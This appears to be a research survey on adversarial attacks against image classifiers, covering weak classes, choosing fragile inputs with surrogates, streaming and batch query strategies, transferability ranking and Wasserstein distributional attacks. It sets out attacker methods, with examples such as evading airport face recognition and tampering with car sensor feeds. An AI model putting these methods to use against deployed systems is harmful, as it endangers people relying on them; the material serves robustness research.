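Cats are still among the weakest classes in later models. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) examined 17 robust CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench. Cat was the weakest class in 13 of them and dog in the other four. Their score is about 1.25 times the average margin on clean images, with misclassified images counted as zero. They treat it as a guaranteed minimum for the l2 change an attacker needs, not as accuracy under attack. The table shows the model with the highest robust accuracy of the 17 (82.32% under an l2 attack)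 and a 2019 model with 69.24%.

| Class | Most robust model | 2019 model |
|---|---|---|
| Automobile | 0.616 | 0.232 |
| Truck | 0.582 | 0.258 |
| Horse | 0.562 | 0.168 |
| Ship | 0.553 | 0.158 |
| Airplane | 0.528 | 0.115 |
| Frog | 0.441 | 0.102 |
| Bird | 0.373 | 0.092 |
| Dog | 0.368 | 0.024 |
| Deer | 0.341 | 0.077 |
| Cat | 0.283 | 0.038 |

Shah and colleagues conclude that more robust models tend to have larger gaps between classes. This is true of the difference between the best and worst class scores, which is 0.33 for the most robust model and 0.23 for the 2019 one. But the relative gap is smaller in the most robust model, where the best class scores only about twice as high as the worst, compared with almost eleven times as high in the 2019 model. Shah and colleagues' own inequality index, which divides by the average score, is also lower for the most robust model, at 0.135 compared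 with 0.327. It seems fairer to say that recent models have improved on every class but are still uneven.

The gaps also appear on datasets other than CIFAR-10. *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports differences of 40 to 50 points between the best and worst classes on several image datasets and up to 80 points on ImageNet. Even on MNIST, where overall robust accuracy was above 95%, the gap was 6 points. In *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025), the most vulnerable CIFAR-10 classes are cat and deer, and training aimed at weak classes narrows the gap but makes some strong classes slightly weaker.

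Different models also tend to have the same weak classes. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured how far each class's accuracy was from the average, then compared these patterns across network designs using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two patterns have the same shape. The similarity was above 0.93 for ordinary CIFAR-10 networks and above 0.92 for five adversarially trained ImageNet networks. Changing the optimizer or the learning schedule made almost no difference. An attacker could therefore learn the weak classes from almost any surrogate, or from a published table. Benz and colleagues warn that this would be dangerous if the weak class were important, such as "human" in a driving system.

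### Why some inputs are fragile

Fragile inputs are close to the boundary between labels almost by definition, but that doesn't explain why some inputs end up there. Xu and colleagues use a simple model to show how adversarial training could widen the differences between classes.

When two classes lie on a line, one tightly clustered and the other spread out, the spread-out class is harder to classify because more of its points stray towards the other class. An attacker who can shift every point by ε in effect moves each cluster ε closer to the other. Adversarial training finds the best boundary for these shifted clusters, which is closer to the spread-out class than the boundary from ordinary training.

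For example, suppose the tight cluster is centred at −2 with a standard deviation of 1, the other is centred at 2 with a standard deviation of 2, and ε is 0.5. Ordinary training puts the boundary at −0.34, and adversarial training moves it to −0.08. This lowers the average error under attack from 15.1% to 14.6%. The easier class's error falls from 12.3% to 7.8%, but the harder class's error rises from 17.9% to 21.5%. Training that minimizes average error can therefore increase the error on a class that is already weak.

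The model incorrectly predicts that adversarial training will lower the easier class's error on clean images. In the real network, the clean error for automobiles rose from 1.8% to 6.1%. The model may explain why the gap widens, but it doesn't explain the general loss of accuracy.

Ambiguity is another likely cause. Benz and colleagues suggest that cats and dogs do badly because they share so many visual features, and Ozbulak and colleagues found that many attacked images ended up in a closely related class, such as another breed of brown dog. Mislabelled images could also look fragile, because a network that classifies them correctly is marked wrong. But they probably explain little of the variation Ozbulak and colleagues measured, because a mislabelled image would have entered their set only if all seven networks had predicted the same wrong label it was given. Ambiguity can't explain every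 failure. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated images that people classified fairly consistently but pairs of robust ImageNet networks confidently classified differently.

Ilyas and colleagues (2019) proposed an influential theory that networks rely on non-robust features, which are patterns that help to predict the label but that a tiny perturbation can add or remove. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated the main experiment behind this theory in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026). They perturbed each training image until a network gave it a randomly chosen label, then trained a new network on the perturbed images with those labels. Nearly all the labels looked wrong to a person, yet the new network classified 62.0% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.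 Only the perturbations connected the images to their new labels, so they must have contained patterns that are useful on real images. Networks trained on the same data would tend to learn the same patterns, which helps to explain why they share weak points.

Crawford and colleagues argue that other attacks exploit "adversarial bugs", blind spots in one particular trained network. To tell the two apart, they trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points and measured how much the perturbation changed the copies' average prediction. A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means as much change as swapping the image for a typical one from the other class. If the average prediction barely changes, the attack has probably exploited a bug. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.10.

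| Perturbation limit | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3 | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6 | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5 | 42.8 |
| 8/255 | 0.2 | 36.6 |
| 16/255 | – | 24.5 |
| 32/255 | – | 3.5 |

Bugs matter most when the perturbation limit is small compared with the network's robustness. At 8/255, attacks on the ordinary network almost never depended on bugs, but more than a third of the successful attacks on the adversarially trained network did, even though such networks are harder to fool overall. Perturbations that depend on bugs would seldom transfer, even from a copy with the same design and training data.

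Small changes to an image also tend to undo perturbations that rely on bugs. Crawford and colleagues built perturbations designed to fool an ordinary network without affecting the copies, then applied small random crops, rotations, flips and colour changes. The network went back to the correct label for 85.7% of the images, compared with 4.5% for normal PGD perturbations. An attack that depends on a bug may therefore fail if the target system crops or rotates its inputs before classifying them.

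These scores describe perturbations, so they don't show how many images are fragile on only one network. An image that fails because of a bug in one copy might fail because of a different bug in another. Raina and Gales found very few images that were fragile on the target alone, but they tested only ordinary networks. Nobody seems to have counted such images for adversarially trained networks, where bugs account for more of the successful attacks at the usual limit.

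## How can an attacker find the fragile inputs?

A white-box attacker can find the fragile inputs by attacking all of them and comparing the margins. Running 20 steps of PGD on every image in CIFAR-10's test set takes 200,000 gradient computations, which is little work for a modern graphics card.

Black-box attackers have less information about the target. Each query to it may cost money or arouse suspicion. The attacker in *Defense That Attacks* (2025) prepares the whole attack on surrogate models without querying the target.

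Surrogates can still help an attacker find fragile images, because models share many of them. When Raina and Gales tried to identify the CIFAR-10 images that were fragile on a target model under PGD, the average confidence of three surrogates gave an F1 score of 0.776, compared with 0.694 for the target's own confidence.

### Batch attacks: many candidates, few queries

*Hybrid Batch Attacks* (Suya, Chi and colleagues, 2019) studies an attacker who has a large pool of images and wants adversarial examples for some of them, using as few queries as possible. The attacker doesn't care which images these are, so should start with the ones that are easiest to attack.

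The main target was the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues. The pool held 1,000 images that the network classified correctly, and the l-infinity limit was 0.05, or about 13/255. The attack, AutoZOOM, sends the target slightly different versions of an image and estimates the gradient from the changes in its probabilities. It stops after 4,000 queries if it has not succeeded. It succeeded on 64.3% of the images. Failed attempts used about 84% of all queries, so an attacker who could skip those images would avoid most of the queries.

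To guess which images are easy, the attacker queries the target once with each clean image and computes

$$\ell(x,y) = \max\left\{0,\;\; \log p(y \mid x) - \max_{c \neq y} \log p(c \mid x)\right\}.$$

This score is the margin computed with the natural logarithms of the probabilities instead of the probabilities themselves. A cat photograph with 0.50 for "cat" and 0.45 for "dog" scores 0.11, and a truck photograph with 0.90 for "truck" and 0.04 for the runner-up scores 3.1. The attacker starts with the image with the lowest score.

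The table gives the average number of queries it took to fool the target on a given share of the pool. The rows for perfect foresight give this number for a hypothetical attacker who knows in advance how many queries each image will need.

| Target | Order of attack | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust CIFAR-10 | Perfect foresight | 34 | 119 | 581 | 2,002 |
| Robust CIFAR-10 | Target's loss | 1,070 | 1,170 | 1,765 | 3,502 |
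| Robust CIFAR-10 | Random | 25,005 | 51,325 | 130,284 | 261,883 |
| ImageNet | Perfect foresight | 7,492 | 16,590 | 49,255 | 114,832 |
| ImageNet | Target's loss | 32,490 | 58,665 | 89,541 | 257,594 |
| ImageNet | Random | 22,178 | 66,532 | 199,595 | 421,365 |

On CIFAR-10, the attacker used about 1,000 queries to check every image once, then only about 70 more to fool the classifier on the first ten. Fooling it on 10% of the pool took 75 times as many queries when attacking the images in random order as when attacking them in order of the target's loss.

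The ImageNet results are less clear. Ordering by loss was less efficient than random order at 1% and more efficient from 2% onwards, but the pool had only 100 photographs, so 1% was a single photograph. The target was an ordinary network, and the attacker had to make it predict the class it rated least likely, which is much harder than causing just any mistake.

The random figure at 1%, 22,178 queries, looks too low, though, because it is half of the 44,354 queries this attack needed per success on average. The random figures at 2%, 5% and 10% are 1.5, 4.5 and 9.5 times that average, so Suya and colleagues seem to have counted only half of the last attack's queries each time. If all of them were counted, random order would need about 44,000 queries to fool the classifier on a first photograph, and ordering by loss would take fewer queries at 1% too.

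Even so, the ordering helped much less on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. At 10% of the pool, it saved 39% of the queries on ImageNet and 99% on CIFAR-10. Suya and colleagues guess that ImageNet networks overfit to natural images, which would make the loss on an unperturbed photograph a poor guide to how hard it is to attack. A simpler reason may also be that the attack succeeded on 95.4% of the ImageNet photographs, so there were few failures to avoid, and even a perfect ordering would have saved only 73% of the queries.

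### Using surrogates first

The full attack of Suya and colleagues adds surrogates and has two stages:

1. The attacker runs PGD on every image against several surrogates. Images that fool more of the surrogates go first, and among those that fool equally many, the ones that needed fewer PGD steps. The attacker sends the perturbed images to the target in this order, one query each, and some of them work straight away.
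2. If that doesn't produce enough adversarial examples, the attacker runs AutoZOOM on the rest, starting from the perturbed images that failed. The target has already returned its probabilities for these, so the attacker can order them by the target's loss without any extra queries.

The two-stage attack needed 20.4 queries on average to fool the robust CIFAR-10 network on ten images. An attacker who took the images in random order, and attacked each one until it succeeded or reached the limit, needed 24,054.

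Most of this reduction in queries comes from trying every image once before sending more queries for any of them. Sending the surrogate-made images in random order, one query each, would have taken 100.8 queries to produce ten successes. Ordering them by the effort they took on the surrogates required about a fifth as many.

The target's loss becomes more useful for choosing images once the direct transfers run out. Fooling the target on another ten images took 1,248 queries when the attacker took them in order of the target's loss, 3,465 in order of effort on the surrogates, and 26,336 in random order.

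These figures come from three surrogates with ordinary training. Their adversarial images fooled the robust target only 10% of the time. With two adversarially trained surrogates the rate was 41%, and the first ten successes took 11.8 queries. Suya and colleagues tried all 31 combinations of the five surrogates, and none transferred well to both ordinary and robust targets. They suggest that an attacker who doesn't know how the target was trained could try several combinations on the first few images and keep the best one.

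On ImageNet, the two-stage attack needed 28 queries for the first photograph, because three of the 100 transferred directly. For ten photographs it needed 78,844 queries, compared with 285,855 in random order. Suya and colleagues explain this improvement with the same guess about overfitting, since the second stage starts from perturbed images instead of natural ones. But the two-stage attack used 2.3 times as many queries as it would have if the attacker had known in advance which photographs needed the fewest, and for the attack on natural images the ratio was 2.2. By that comparison, the loss was no better at predicting which photographs would need the fewest queries when the attacker started from perturbed images.

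All of this assumes the target returns its full class probabilities. If it returned only a label, the attacker could still rank images by the effort needed to fool the surrogates, but couldn't compute the target's loss.

### Streams: inputs that pass only once

A batch attacker can look through the whole pool before choosing which inputs to attack. In *Online Adversarial Attacks*, Mladenovic, Bose and colleagues (2021) studied an attacker who sees inputs one at a time, such as someone intercepting the data between a car's sensors and its controller. This attacker must either attack each input immediately or let it go for good. To avoid detection, the attacker can attack only $k$ of the $n$ inputs in the stream.

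This is a version of the secretary problem, in which an employer interviews $n$ candidates in random order and must accept or reject each one on the spot. In the $k$-secretary problem, the employer hires $k$ of them and tries to maximize their total value. For the attacker, an input's value is the loss the target would have on it after the attack.

The usual solution is to observe some inputs before choosing which to attack. Mladenovic and colleagues propose a rule called VIRTUAL+, in which the attacker lets the first $t$ inputs pass and keeps a list of the $k$ highest values among them. The attacker then attacks any later input whose value is at least as high as the lowest on the list. The new value replaces the lowest one, so the threshold rises with each attack. The attacker stops after $k$ attacks.

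Suppose $k$ is 2, $t$ is 4, and the stream has ten images with these values:

1.2, 0.4, 2.1, 0.9, 0.7, 1.5, 1.8, 3.0, 0.2, 2.6

After four images, the list holds 2.1 and 1.2. The fifth image is below 1.2, so the attacker skips it. The sixth, at 1.5, is above 1.2, so the attacker attacks it, and the list becomes 2.1 and 1.5. The seventh, at 1.8, is above 1.5, so the attacker attacks it too, which uses up the budget and brings the total to 3.3. The best two images, at 3.0 and 2.6, came after the budget was used up and would have given 5.6.

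The competitive ratio measures how good such a rule is. It compares the total value the attacker gets, averaged over all the orders in which the inputs could arrive, with the total from the best $k$ inputs. A rule has competitive ratio $C$ if the attacker is sure of at least a fraction $C$ of the best total in a long stream, whatever the values are. For $k=1$, the highest possible ratio is $1/e$, or about 0.37. For $k=2$, if the attacker watches a share $s$ of the stream before choosing, VIRTUAL+ guarantees at least

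$$3s - s^2\,(3 - 2\ln s).$$

This is highest when $s$ is about 0.38, where it equals 0.427. For $k=3$ and $k=4$ the best guarantees are 0.457 and 0.477.

The attacker usually can't see the target's loss and has to use a surrogate model's loss instead. Mladenovic and colleagues show that the guarantee is then at least γ times its original value, where γ is the chance that an input among the true top $k$ is also among the surrogate's top $k$. If γ were 0.6, the guarantee for $k=2$ could fall from 0.427 to about 0.26.

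The attacker did far better in experiments than these worst-case guarantees. Mladenovic and colleagues streamed the CIFAR-10 and MNIST test sets in random order and let the attacker choose 1,000 of the 10,000 images using only a surrogate's loss. The table gives the percentage of those 1,000 attacks that fooled the target. In the last column, the attacker sees the whole stream before choosing.

| Target | Attack | Random choice | VIRTUAL+ | Whole stream seen first |
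|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust CIFAR-10 | PGD | 38.7 | 94.2 | 98.0 |
| Robust CIFAR-10 | Fast gradient sign | 32.5 | 91.7 | 97.2 |
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 | PGD | 68.6 | 79.5 | 79.9 |
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 | Fast gradient sign | 59.2 | 85.2 | 86.5 |
| Robust MNIST | PGD | 1.9 | 11.1 | 16.1 |
| Robust MNIST | Fast gradient sign | 2.1 | 12.7 | 18.9 |
| Ordinary MNIST | PGD | 67.9 | 49.7 | 49.6 |
| Ordinary MNIST | Fast gradient sign | 45.7 | 82.9 | 83.6 |

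Choosing the images raised PGD's success rate on a robust CIFAR-10 classifier from 38.7% to 94.2%. The rule for choosing them also mattered, since three older watch-then-choose rules reached only 53.2% to 72.8% in the same test.

The robust MNIST figures are low because few images were vulnerable. A random success rate of 1.9% means that PGD worked on only about 190 of the 10,000 images, and the attacker had to choose 1,000. With a budget of ten, the success rate was 48.3%.

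The last column probably shows the result of picking the highest surrogate losses in the whole stream. Mladenovic and colleagues present it as an upper limit calculated from the target's true losses, but that can't be right for ordinary MNIST, where the column's 49.6% under PGD is below the 67.9% from random choice. An attacker who knew the target's losses would never do worse than chance. If the column does use surrogate losses, 98.0% is the most this ranking can achieve on robust CIFAR-10, and an attacker with better information could reach 100%.

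### Why robust models were sometimes easier

On CIFAR-10, a randomly chosen PGD attack was much less likely to succeed against a robust target than against an ordinary one. But when the attacker chose the images, attacks succeeded more often against robust targets (94.2%) than against ordinary ones (79.5%).

Mladenovic and colleagues explain this by plotting how often attacks on MNIST fail at each level of surrogate loss. Attacks with a very high surrogate loss almost always worked against robust targets, but a substantial share of them failed against ordinary targets. An attacker who chose images by surrogate loss therefore often picked the wrong ones when the target was ordinary.

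The fast gradient sign method overtook PGD on ordinary targets for a similar reason. PGD can raise the surrogate's loss very high on almost any image, even when the perturbation has little effect on the target, so the loss is less useful for finding fragile images. The fast gradient sign method is a weaker attack, and the loss it produces differs more between easy and hard images. On ordinary MNIST, choosing images by surrogate loss made PGD less successful than choosing them at random.

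Some of the 94.2% may be images that the target misclassifies even without an attack. The robust network of Mądry and colleagues misclassifies about 1,270 of the 10,000 clean test images. If the targets here were similar, the attacker could have filled most of a budget of 1,000 with such images.

The experiment is also easier for the attacker than a real stream would be. The attacker needs each image's correct label to compute the loss, and someone intercepting a camera feed would have to guess it. The guarantees also assume that images arrive in random order, but consecutive frames from a car's camera look much alike.

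### Can an attacker predict whether one attack will transfer?

Choosing inputs with surrogates works only if the attacker can tell in advance which attacks are likely to transfer. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, argue that without the target's parameters, it is practically impossible to predict whether an individual attack will transfer. They have in mind attackers who can't risk failure. Someone trying to get past an airport's face recognition system, for instance, wouldn't accept a 20% chance of being caught.

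In their first experiment, the attacker knew everything about the targets except their weights. They trained a surrogate on MNIST and then 100 targets with the same design, training data and algorithm, varying only the random starting weights. They made 100 different perturbations for each of 1,000 images and tested every one on every target. On average, an adversarial example fooled only 8% of the targets, and very few images had an average above 80%. With a larger network on CIFAR-10, the average was 36%.

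Katzir and Elovici also compared two CIFAR-10 surrogates that differed only in their starting weights. They ran matching attacks on both and checked whether the resulting adversarial examples fooled the same targets. The outcomes agreed 80% of the time, but only 27% once they excluded examples that fooled no target. They conclude that an attacker can't use a surrogate to predict the outcome of a particular attack, and that attackers who are sensitive to failure probably can't rely on transfer.

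However, the 27% is a harsh score for the surrogates because it leaves out examples that never worked. Those were all cases of agreement, so leaving them out was bound to lower the figure. They would also help an attacker with many images decide which ones to skip.

Other results from the same experiments suggest that choosing images should work. On MNIST, the share of targets that an adversarial example fooled had a standard deviation of 0.18 across all the examples, but only 0.02 on average among the 100 perturbations of a single image. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 0.45 and 0.19. The chance of success therefore depended much more on the image than on the perturbation. An attacker who can change images can exploit this, but the person at the airport can't, because they have only one face.

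### Ranking many inputs

*Ranking the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Levy, Amit, Elovici and colleagues, 2022) treats the unknown target as a random draw from all the models it might plausibly be. The best adversarial example to send is then the one that would fool the largest share of those models.

The attacker can't test them all, so Levy and colleagues use one surrogate to make the adversarial examples and three others, $f_1$ to $f_3$, to score them:

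$$S(x') = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3}\left(1 - p_j(y \mid x')\right),$$

where $x'$ is the perturbed image and $p_j(y \mid x')$ is the probability that $f_j$ gives the correct label. A score near 1 means that all three have almost ruled out the right answer. They could have simply counted how many of the three each example fools, but that would leave many examples tied, and the averaged probabilities ranked them better.

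The table gives the percentage of PGD attacks that fooled the target, for four of the tested combinations. Images that the target misclassified without an attack are excluded, so ordinary mistakes don't inflate the results. The perturbation limit was 1/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for the other datasets.

| Images | Surrogate and target | All images | Top 20% | Top 10% | Top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
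| ImageNet | ViT-B/16 to DenseNet-121 | 39.4 | 93.4 | 97.9 | 99.0 |
| Chest X-rays | DenseNet-121 to ViT | 24.7 | 70.7 | 83.4 | 88.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT to ResNet-18 | 6.5 | 27.7 | 44.9 | 61.4 |
| Road signs | DenseNet-121 to ViT | 1.7 | 6.7 | 10.0 | 20.0 |

On ImageNet, an attacker who sent only the top-ranked 5% would almost always succeed, though a random attack on the same target would usually fail. On CIFAR-10, where transfer was rare, ranking raised the success rate more than ninefold, but almost two in five of the top-ranked attacks still failed. Ranking was least reliable on the road signs, a dataset of only about 3,000 images. Levy and colleagues suspect that surrogates trained on so little data don't resemble the target closely enough.

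Levy and colleagues also tried a method that takes less computation, ranking images by a single surrogate's confidence in the clean image or by how much random noise changed that confidence. This helped in only 45 of 100 combinations of surrogate, target and dataset, and only for the single top-ranked image. Ozbulak and colleagues had found that class probabilities on clean images help to predict transfer, but Levy and colleagues point out that the earlier work used the target's own probabilities.

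Their method uses three models where the lower-compute method uses one, and it scores the perturbed image instead of the clean one. The comparison doesn't show how much each change contributes.

They also tested an attacker who has to use one particular image. They made 27 perturbations of it, with different random starts and step sizes, and sent the one with the highest score. In many cases this modestly improved the chance of success, but it was less effective than choosing among images. This fits Katzir and Elovici's finding that different perturbations of the same image usually had similar chances of transferring.

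Ranking therefore overcomes much of their objection for an attacker with many inputs, who only needs to do better than chance. But it can't guarantee that any one attack will succeed, and the attacker can't check the ranking without querying the target. Ranking also depends on having surrogates that resemble the target. Levy and colleagues used neural networks trained on the same data as both surrogates and targets. When Katzir and Elovici sent adversarial examples made on a neural network to random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, 74% of the attacks succeeded. But an example's success rate on the random forests had a correlation of only 0.24 with its success rate on neural networks, so ranking examples on neural networks would have done little to help an attacker choose which ones to send.

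## What if the attacker can also decide how much to change each input?

In a distributional attack, the limit applies to the average change over all the images, so the attacker can fool easy images with small changes and make larger changes to harder ones. If the limit is instead 8/255 on each image, the attacker gains nothing by using only 2/255 on an easy one. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) ran distributional attacks on the leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*. The network kept about 74% accuracy with a limit of 8/255 on each image, but only 28.5% with the same limit on the average change.

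Every image still counts once in these results, because the attacker varies only how much to change each image, not how often to sample it.

### How to measure the average change

The limit is usually on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far apart two collections of data are. For a test set and an altered copy, each way of pairing the original images with altered ones that have the same label gives an average difference between paired images. The Wasserstein distance is the lowest of these averages.

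There are several kinds of average, and a number $p$ sets which one applies. If the attacker changes image $i$ by $\delta_i$, the $p$-Wasserstein distance between the original and altered test sets is at most

$$\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|\delta_i\|^p\right)^{1/p}.$$

The Wasserstein distance can be lower than the formula gives if pairing the images differently reduces the average. For $p=1$ the formula is the plain average. For $p=2$ it is the square root of the average squared change, which gives large changes more weight. The $p$-Wasserstein ball of radius ε around a test set contains every altered version of that set within distance ε, and the attacker can choose any of them.

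As $p$ grows, the largest change matters more. If the largest change is $M$, the formula gives a value between $M/N^{1/p}$ and $M$, and $N^{1/p}$ approaches 1 as $p$ increases. At $p=\infty$ the formula gives $M$ itself, so limiting it is the same as putting the usual limit on each image. For example, if an attacker changes three images out of five by 2, 4 and 10, the formula gives 3.2 for $p=1$, 4.9 for $p=2$, 8.5 for $p=10$ and 10 for $p=\infty$.

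Staib and Jegelka (2017) proved in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training* that a distributional attacker is at least as strong as an ordinary attacker with the same ε. If no image changes by more than ε, the average change can't exceed ε, so the distributional attacker can use any perturbations the ordinary attacker can.

The name can be confusing because *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (2019) applies the same distance within a single image, to measure how far the attacker moves brightness between pixels. Each image has its own limit.

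### An example with five images

Suppose a test set has five images, and the smallest changes that would make the network misclassify them are 0, 2, 4, 10 and 20 colour levels out of 255. The first is 0 because the network already misclassifies that image. The table shows what an attacker can do with a limit of 8.

| What the limit of 8 applies to | Total budget | Cost of fooling the other four images | Accuracy |
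|---|---|---|---|
| Each image | None (8 per image) | 2, 4, 10, 20 | 40% |
| Root mean square | 5 × 8² = 320 | 4, 16, 100, 400 | 20% |
| Plain average | 5 × 8 = 40 | 2, 4, 10, 20 | 0% |

With a limit on each image, the attacker can't fool the images at 10 and 20. With a root-mean-square limit, the attacker can fool the images at 2, 4 and 10, but not the one at 20. The squared changes for the first three add up to 120, which leaves 200, and the last image needs 400. With a plain average limit, the attacker can fool all four, because the changes add up to 36 and the limit allows a total of 40.

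The attacker does best by starting with the image that needs the smallest change to be misclassified and working upwards. *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (Ho-Nguyen and Wright, 2020) shows that this is a fractional knapsack problem, like filling a bag of limited capacity with goods that can be cut into pieces. Taking a piece of an image means altering it only some of the times it appears. With the leftover 200, the attacker could alter the last image half the time, which would lower accuracy from 20% to 10%. Splitting images matters little in a real test set, because the attacker never needs to split more than one, and one image in CIFAR-10's test set accounts for only 0.01 percentage points of accuracy.

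The distributional attacker's priorities are almost the reverse of those in weighted sampling, where the attacker concentrates on the images that fail by the most. The distributional attacker leaves images that the network already misclassifies unchanged and changes images near the boundary only slightly. Most of the change goes to the most distant images that the attacker can still push across the boundary within the limit. With the root-mean-square limit, which counts squared distance, the image at distance 10 accounts for 100 of the 120 units that the attacker uses.

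A distributional attack can succeed even when no image is fragile at the usual limit. Suppose all five images must change by 10 to be misclassified. An ordinary attacker with a limit of 8 can't cause any errors, and sampling some images more often wouldn't help. But a distributional attacker can leave some images alone and use their share of the budget on the rest. This causes three errors under a root-mean-square limit of 8, which cuts accuracy from 100% to 40%, or four under an average limit of 8, which cuts it to 20%.

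### Using gradients to divide the budget

An attacker who knows how far each image is from the boundary can easily choose the images, but these distances are hard to compute for a neural network. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, used gradients instead. They believe theirs was the first attack designed for a distributional limit. Earlier work had trained networks with such limits in mind but tested them with ordinary attacks.

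Write $g_i$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to image $i$, and $\|g_i\|_1$ for the sum of its absolute values. With a root-mean-square limit on l-infinity changes, the one-step version of the attack is

$$\delta_i = \varepsilon \cdot \frac{\|g_i\|_1}{G}\cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_i), \qquad G = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\|g_j\|_1^2}\,.$$

Without the fraction, this is the fast gradient sign method. The fraction gives more of the budget to images whose loss rises faster. For example, if two images have gradient sizes of 1 and 7, then $G$ is 5. With a limit of 8, the attacker changes the first image by 1.6 and the second by 11.2, and the root mean square of those changes is 8. A larger $p$ divides the budget more equally, and at $p=\infty$ every image gets the same ε.

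The full attack takes 50 small steps of this kind, as PGD does. If the average change goes over the limit, the attacker shrinks all the perturbations by the same factor.

This works only with a suitable loss. The usual loss keeps rising after an image fails, so the attacker would go on spending budget on images that the network already gets wrong. Bai and colleagues therefore adapted a loss from AutoAttack that compares the network's top scores. Write $z_y$ for the network's raw score for the correct label and $z_{(1)}$, $z_{(2)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ for its three highest scores. Their version is

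$$-\frac{z_y - z_{(2)}}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

when the network is right, and 0 when it is wrong. The gradient is then zero for any misclassified image, which gets no more of the budget.

The table gives the mean accuracy, in per cent, of networks from RobustBench under attack. AutoAttack has a limit on the size of the change to each image, while in the other columns the same limit applies to the root mean square of the changes across images.

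| Norm and limit | AutoAttack | Usual loss | AutoAttack's score-based loss | Loss that ignores failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity, 8/255 | 57.66 | 61.32 | 79.00 | 45.46 |
| l2, 1/2 | 75.78 | 74.62 | 78.69 | 61.69 |

Only the last column shows a clear benefit from the distributional limit. The 79.00% accuracy can't be close to the worst case, because AutoAttack's perturbations also satisfy the root-mean-square limit and reduce accuracy to 57.66%. The attack with that loss must have missed many perturbations that would have worked.

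Le and colleagues give a more general reason not to rely on the usual loss. With ten classes, a network can classify an image correctly with a loss of almost 2.30 if it gives every class nearly the same probability. It can also misclassify an image with a loss of only 0.69 if it splits its probability evenly between the correct label and another one (Le and colleagues count ties as errors). A network that classifies every image correctly can therefore have a higher loss than one that gets every image wrong. They prove that even when the attacker finds the true worst case for the loss, a network with perfect robust accuracy can have a higher worst-case loss than one with almost no robust accuracy.

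There were also large differences between networks that the means don't show. Under AutoAttack, two of the networks had nearly the same accuracy, 66.58% and 66.11%. Under the distributional attack, the first fell to 47.97% and the second only to 59.34%. The second network may really be more robust, or the gradients may have been less useful for finding its weak points.

### Stronger attacks since 2023

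The 2023 attack turned out to be far from the worst case. Its gradient rule spends budget on images that never reach the boundary, and may push others further past it than necessary. Le and colleagues avoid both problems by searching for perturbations first and dividing the budget afterwards:

1. For each correctly classified image, find the wrong labels with the highest scores (three of them for CIFAR-10).
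2. Move the image towards each of these labels in steps of 2/255, for up to 16 steps, and stop as soon as the network misclassifies it.
3. Narrow down where the label changed by repeatedly testing the midpoint between the last correct image and the first misclassified one. Keep the closest misclassified version found for any of the labels.
4. Choose which images to alter by solving the knapsack problem with the distances found.

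The table gives accuracy in per cent for four of the ten CIFAR-10 networks tested, with an l-infinity limit of 8/255. The first is the RobustBench leader. The figures for a limit on each image come from the strongest ordinary attack run on all four networks.

| Network | No attack | Each image | Root mean square, 2023 attack | Root mean square, new attack | Plain average, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
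| Wide ResNet, 94 layers | 93.68 | 73.82 | 58.72 | 42.57 | 28.53 |
| Wide ResNet, 70 layers | 93.25 | 70.84 | 55.57 | 38.32 | 24.87 |
| Wide ResNet, 28 layers | 93.69 | 65.84 | 52.38 | 40.76 | 27.69 |
| ResNet-18 | 84.59 | 56.01 | 46.71 | 25.19 | 12.89 |

Accuracy under an ordinary attack doesn't fully predict accuracy under a distributional one. The 28-layer network is five points less accurate than the 70-layer one when the limit applies to each image, but slightly more accurate when it applies to either kind of average.

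Most of the improvement seems to come from dividing the budget better. One of the ten networks had ordinary training and scored zero under every distributional attack. The other nine had a mean accuracy of 50.6% under the 2023 attack with a root-mean-square limit. Le and colleagues then used the 2023 attack only to search for perturbations, running it at the usual limit and at four times that limit. They narrowed down the boundary as in step 3 and chose the images by solving the knapsack problem. This lowered the mean to 37.4%, and replacing the 2023 attack with their own search lowered it to 32.8%.

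As with any attack, these figures are only upper limits on worst-case accuracy. The new search is also weaker than the strongest attack in the table at ordinary attacks, which limit the change to each image. It left the RobustBench leader with 76.05% accuracy, while the strongest attack left it with 73.82%.

### Do the altered images still look the same?

One objection to an average limit is that some images change by more than 8/255 and may look different to a person. In the five-image example, fooling the classifier on the last image takes a change of 20/255, two and a half times the limit.

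The results for the RobustBench leader show roughly how much this matters. The new search left it with 76.05% accuracy when the limit applied to each image and 42.57% when it applied to the root mean square across images. Since the attacker starts with the images that need the smallest changes, the difference consists of images that needed changes of more than 8 levels, which make up about a third of the test set.

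The changes to these images were mostly moderate, though. Their root mean square was at most about 14 levels, since anything larger would have exceeded the overall limit. When the limit was on the plain average, the attacker changed almost half the images by more than 8 levels, but those changes averaged no more than 17. The search also limited the change to any image to 32 levels.

An attacker could use the budget to replace some pictures completely. With a plain average limit of 8 levels, the budget for 10,000 images could change only 313 of them by the full 255 levels. That would lower accuracy by at most about three percentage points, so the large drops must come mainly from smaller changes.

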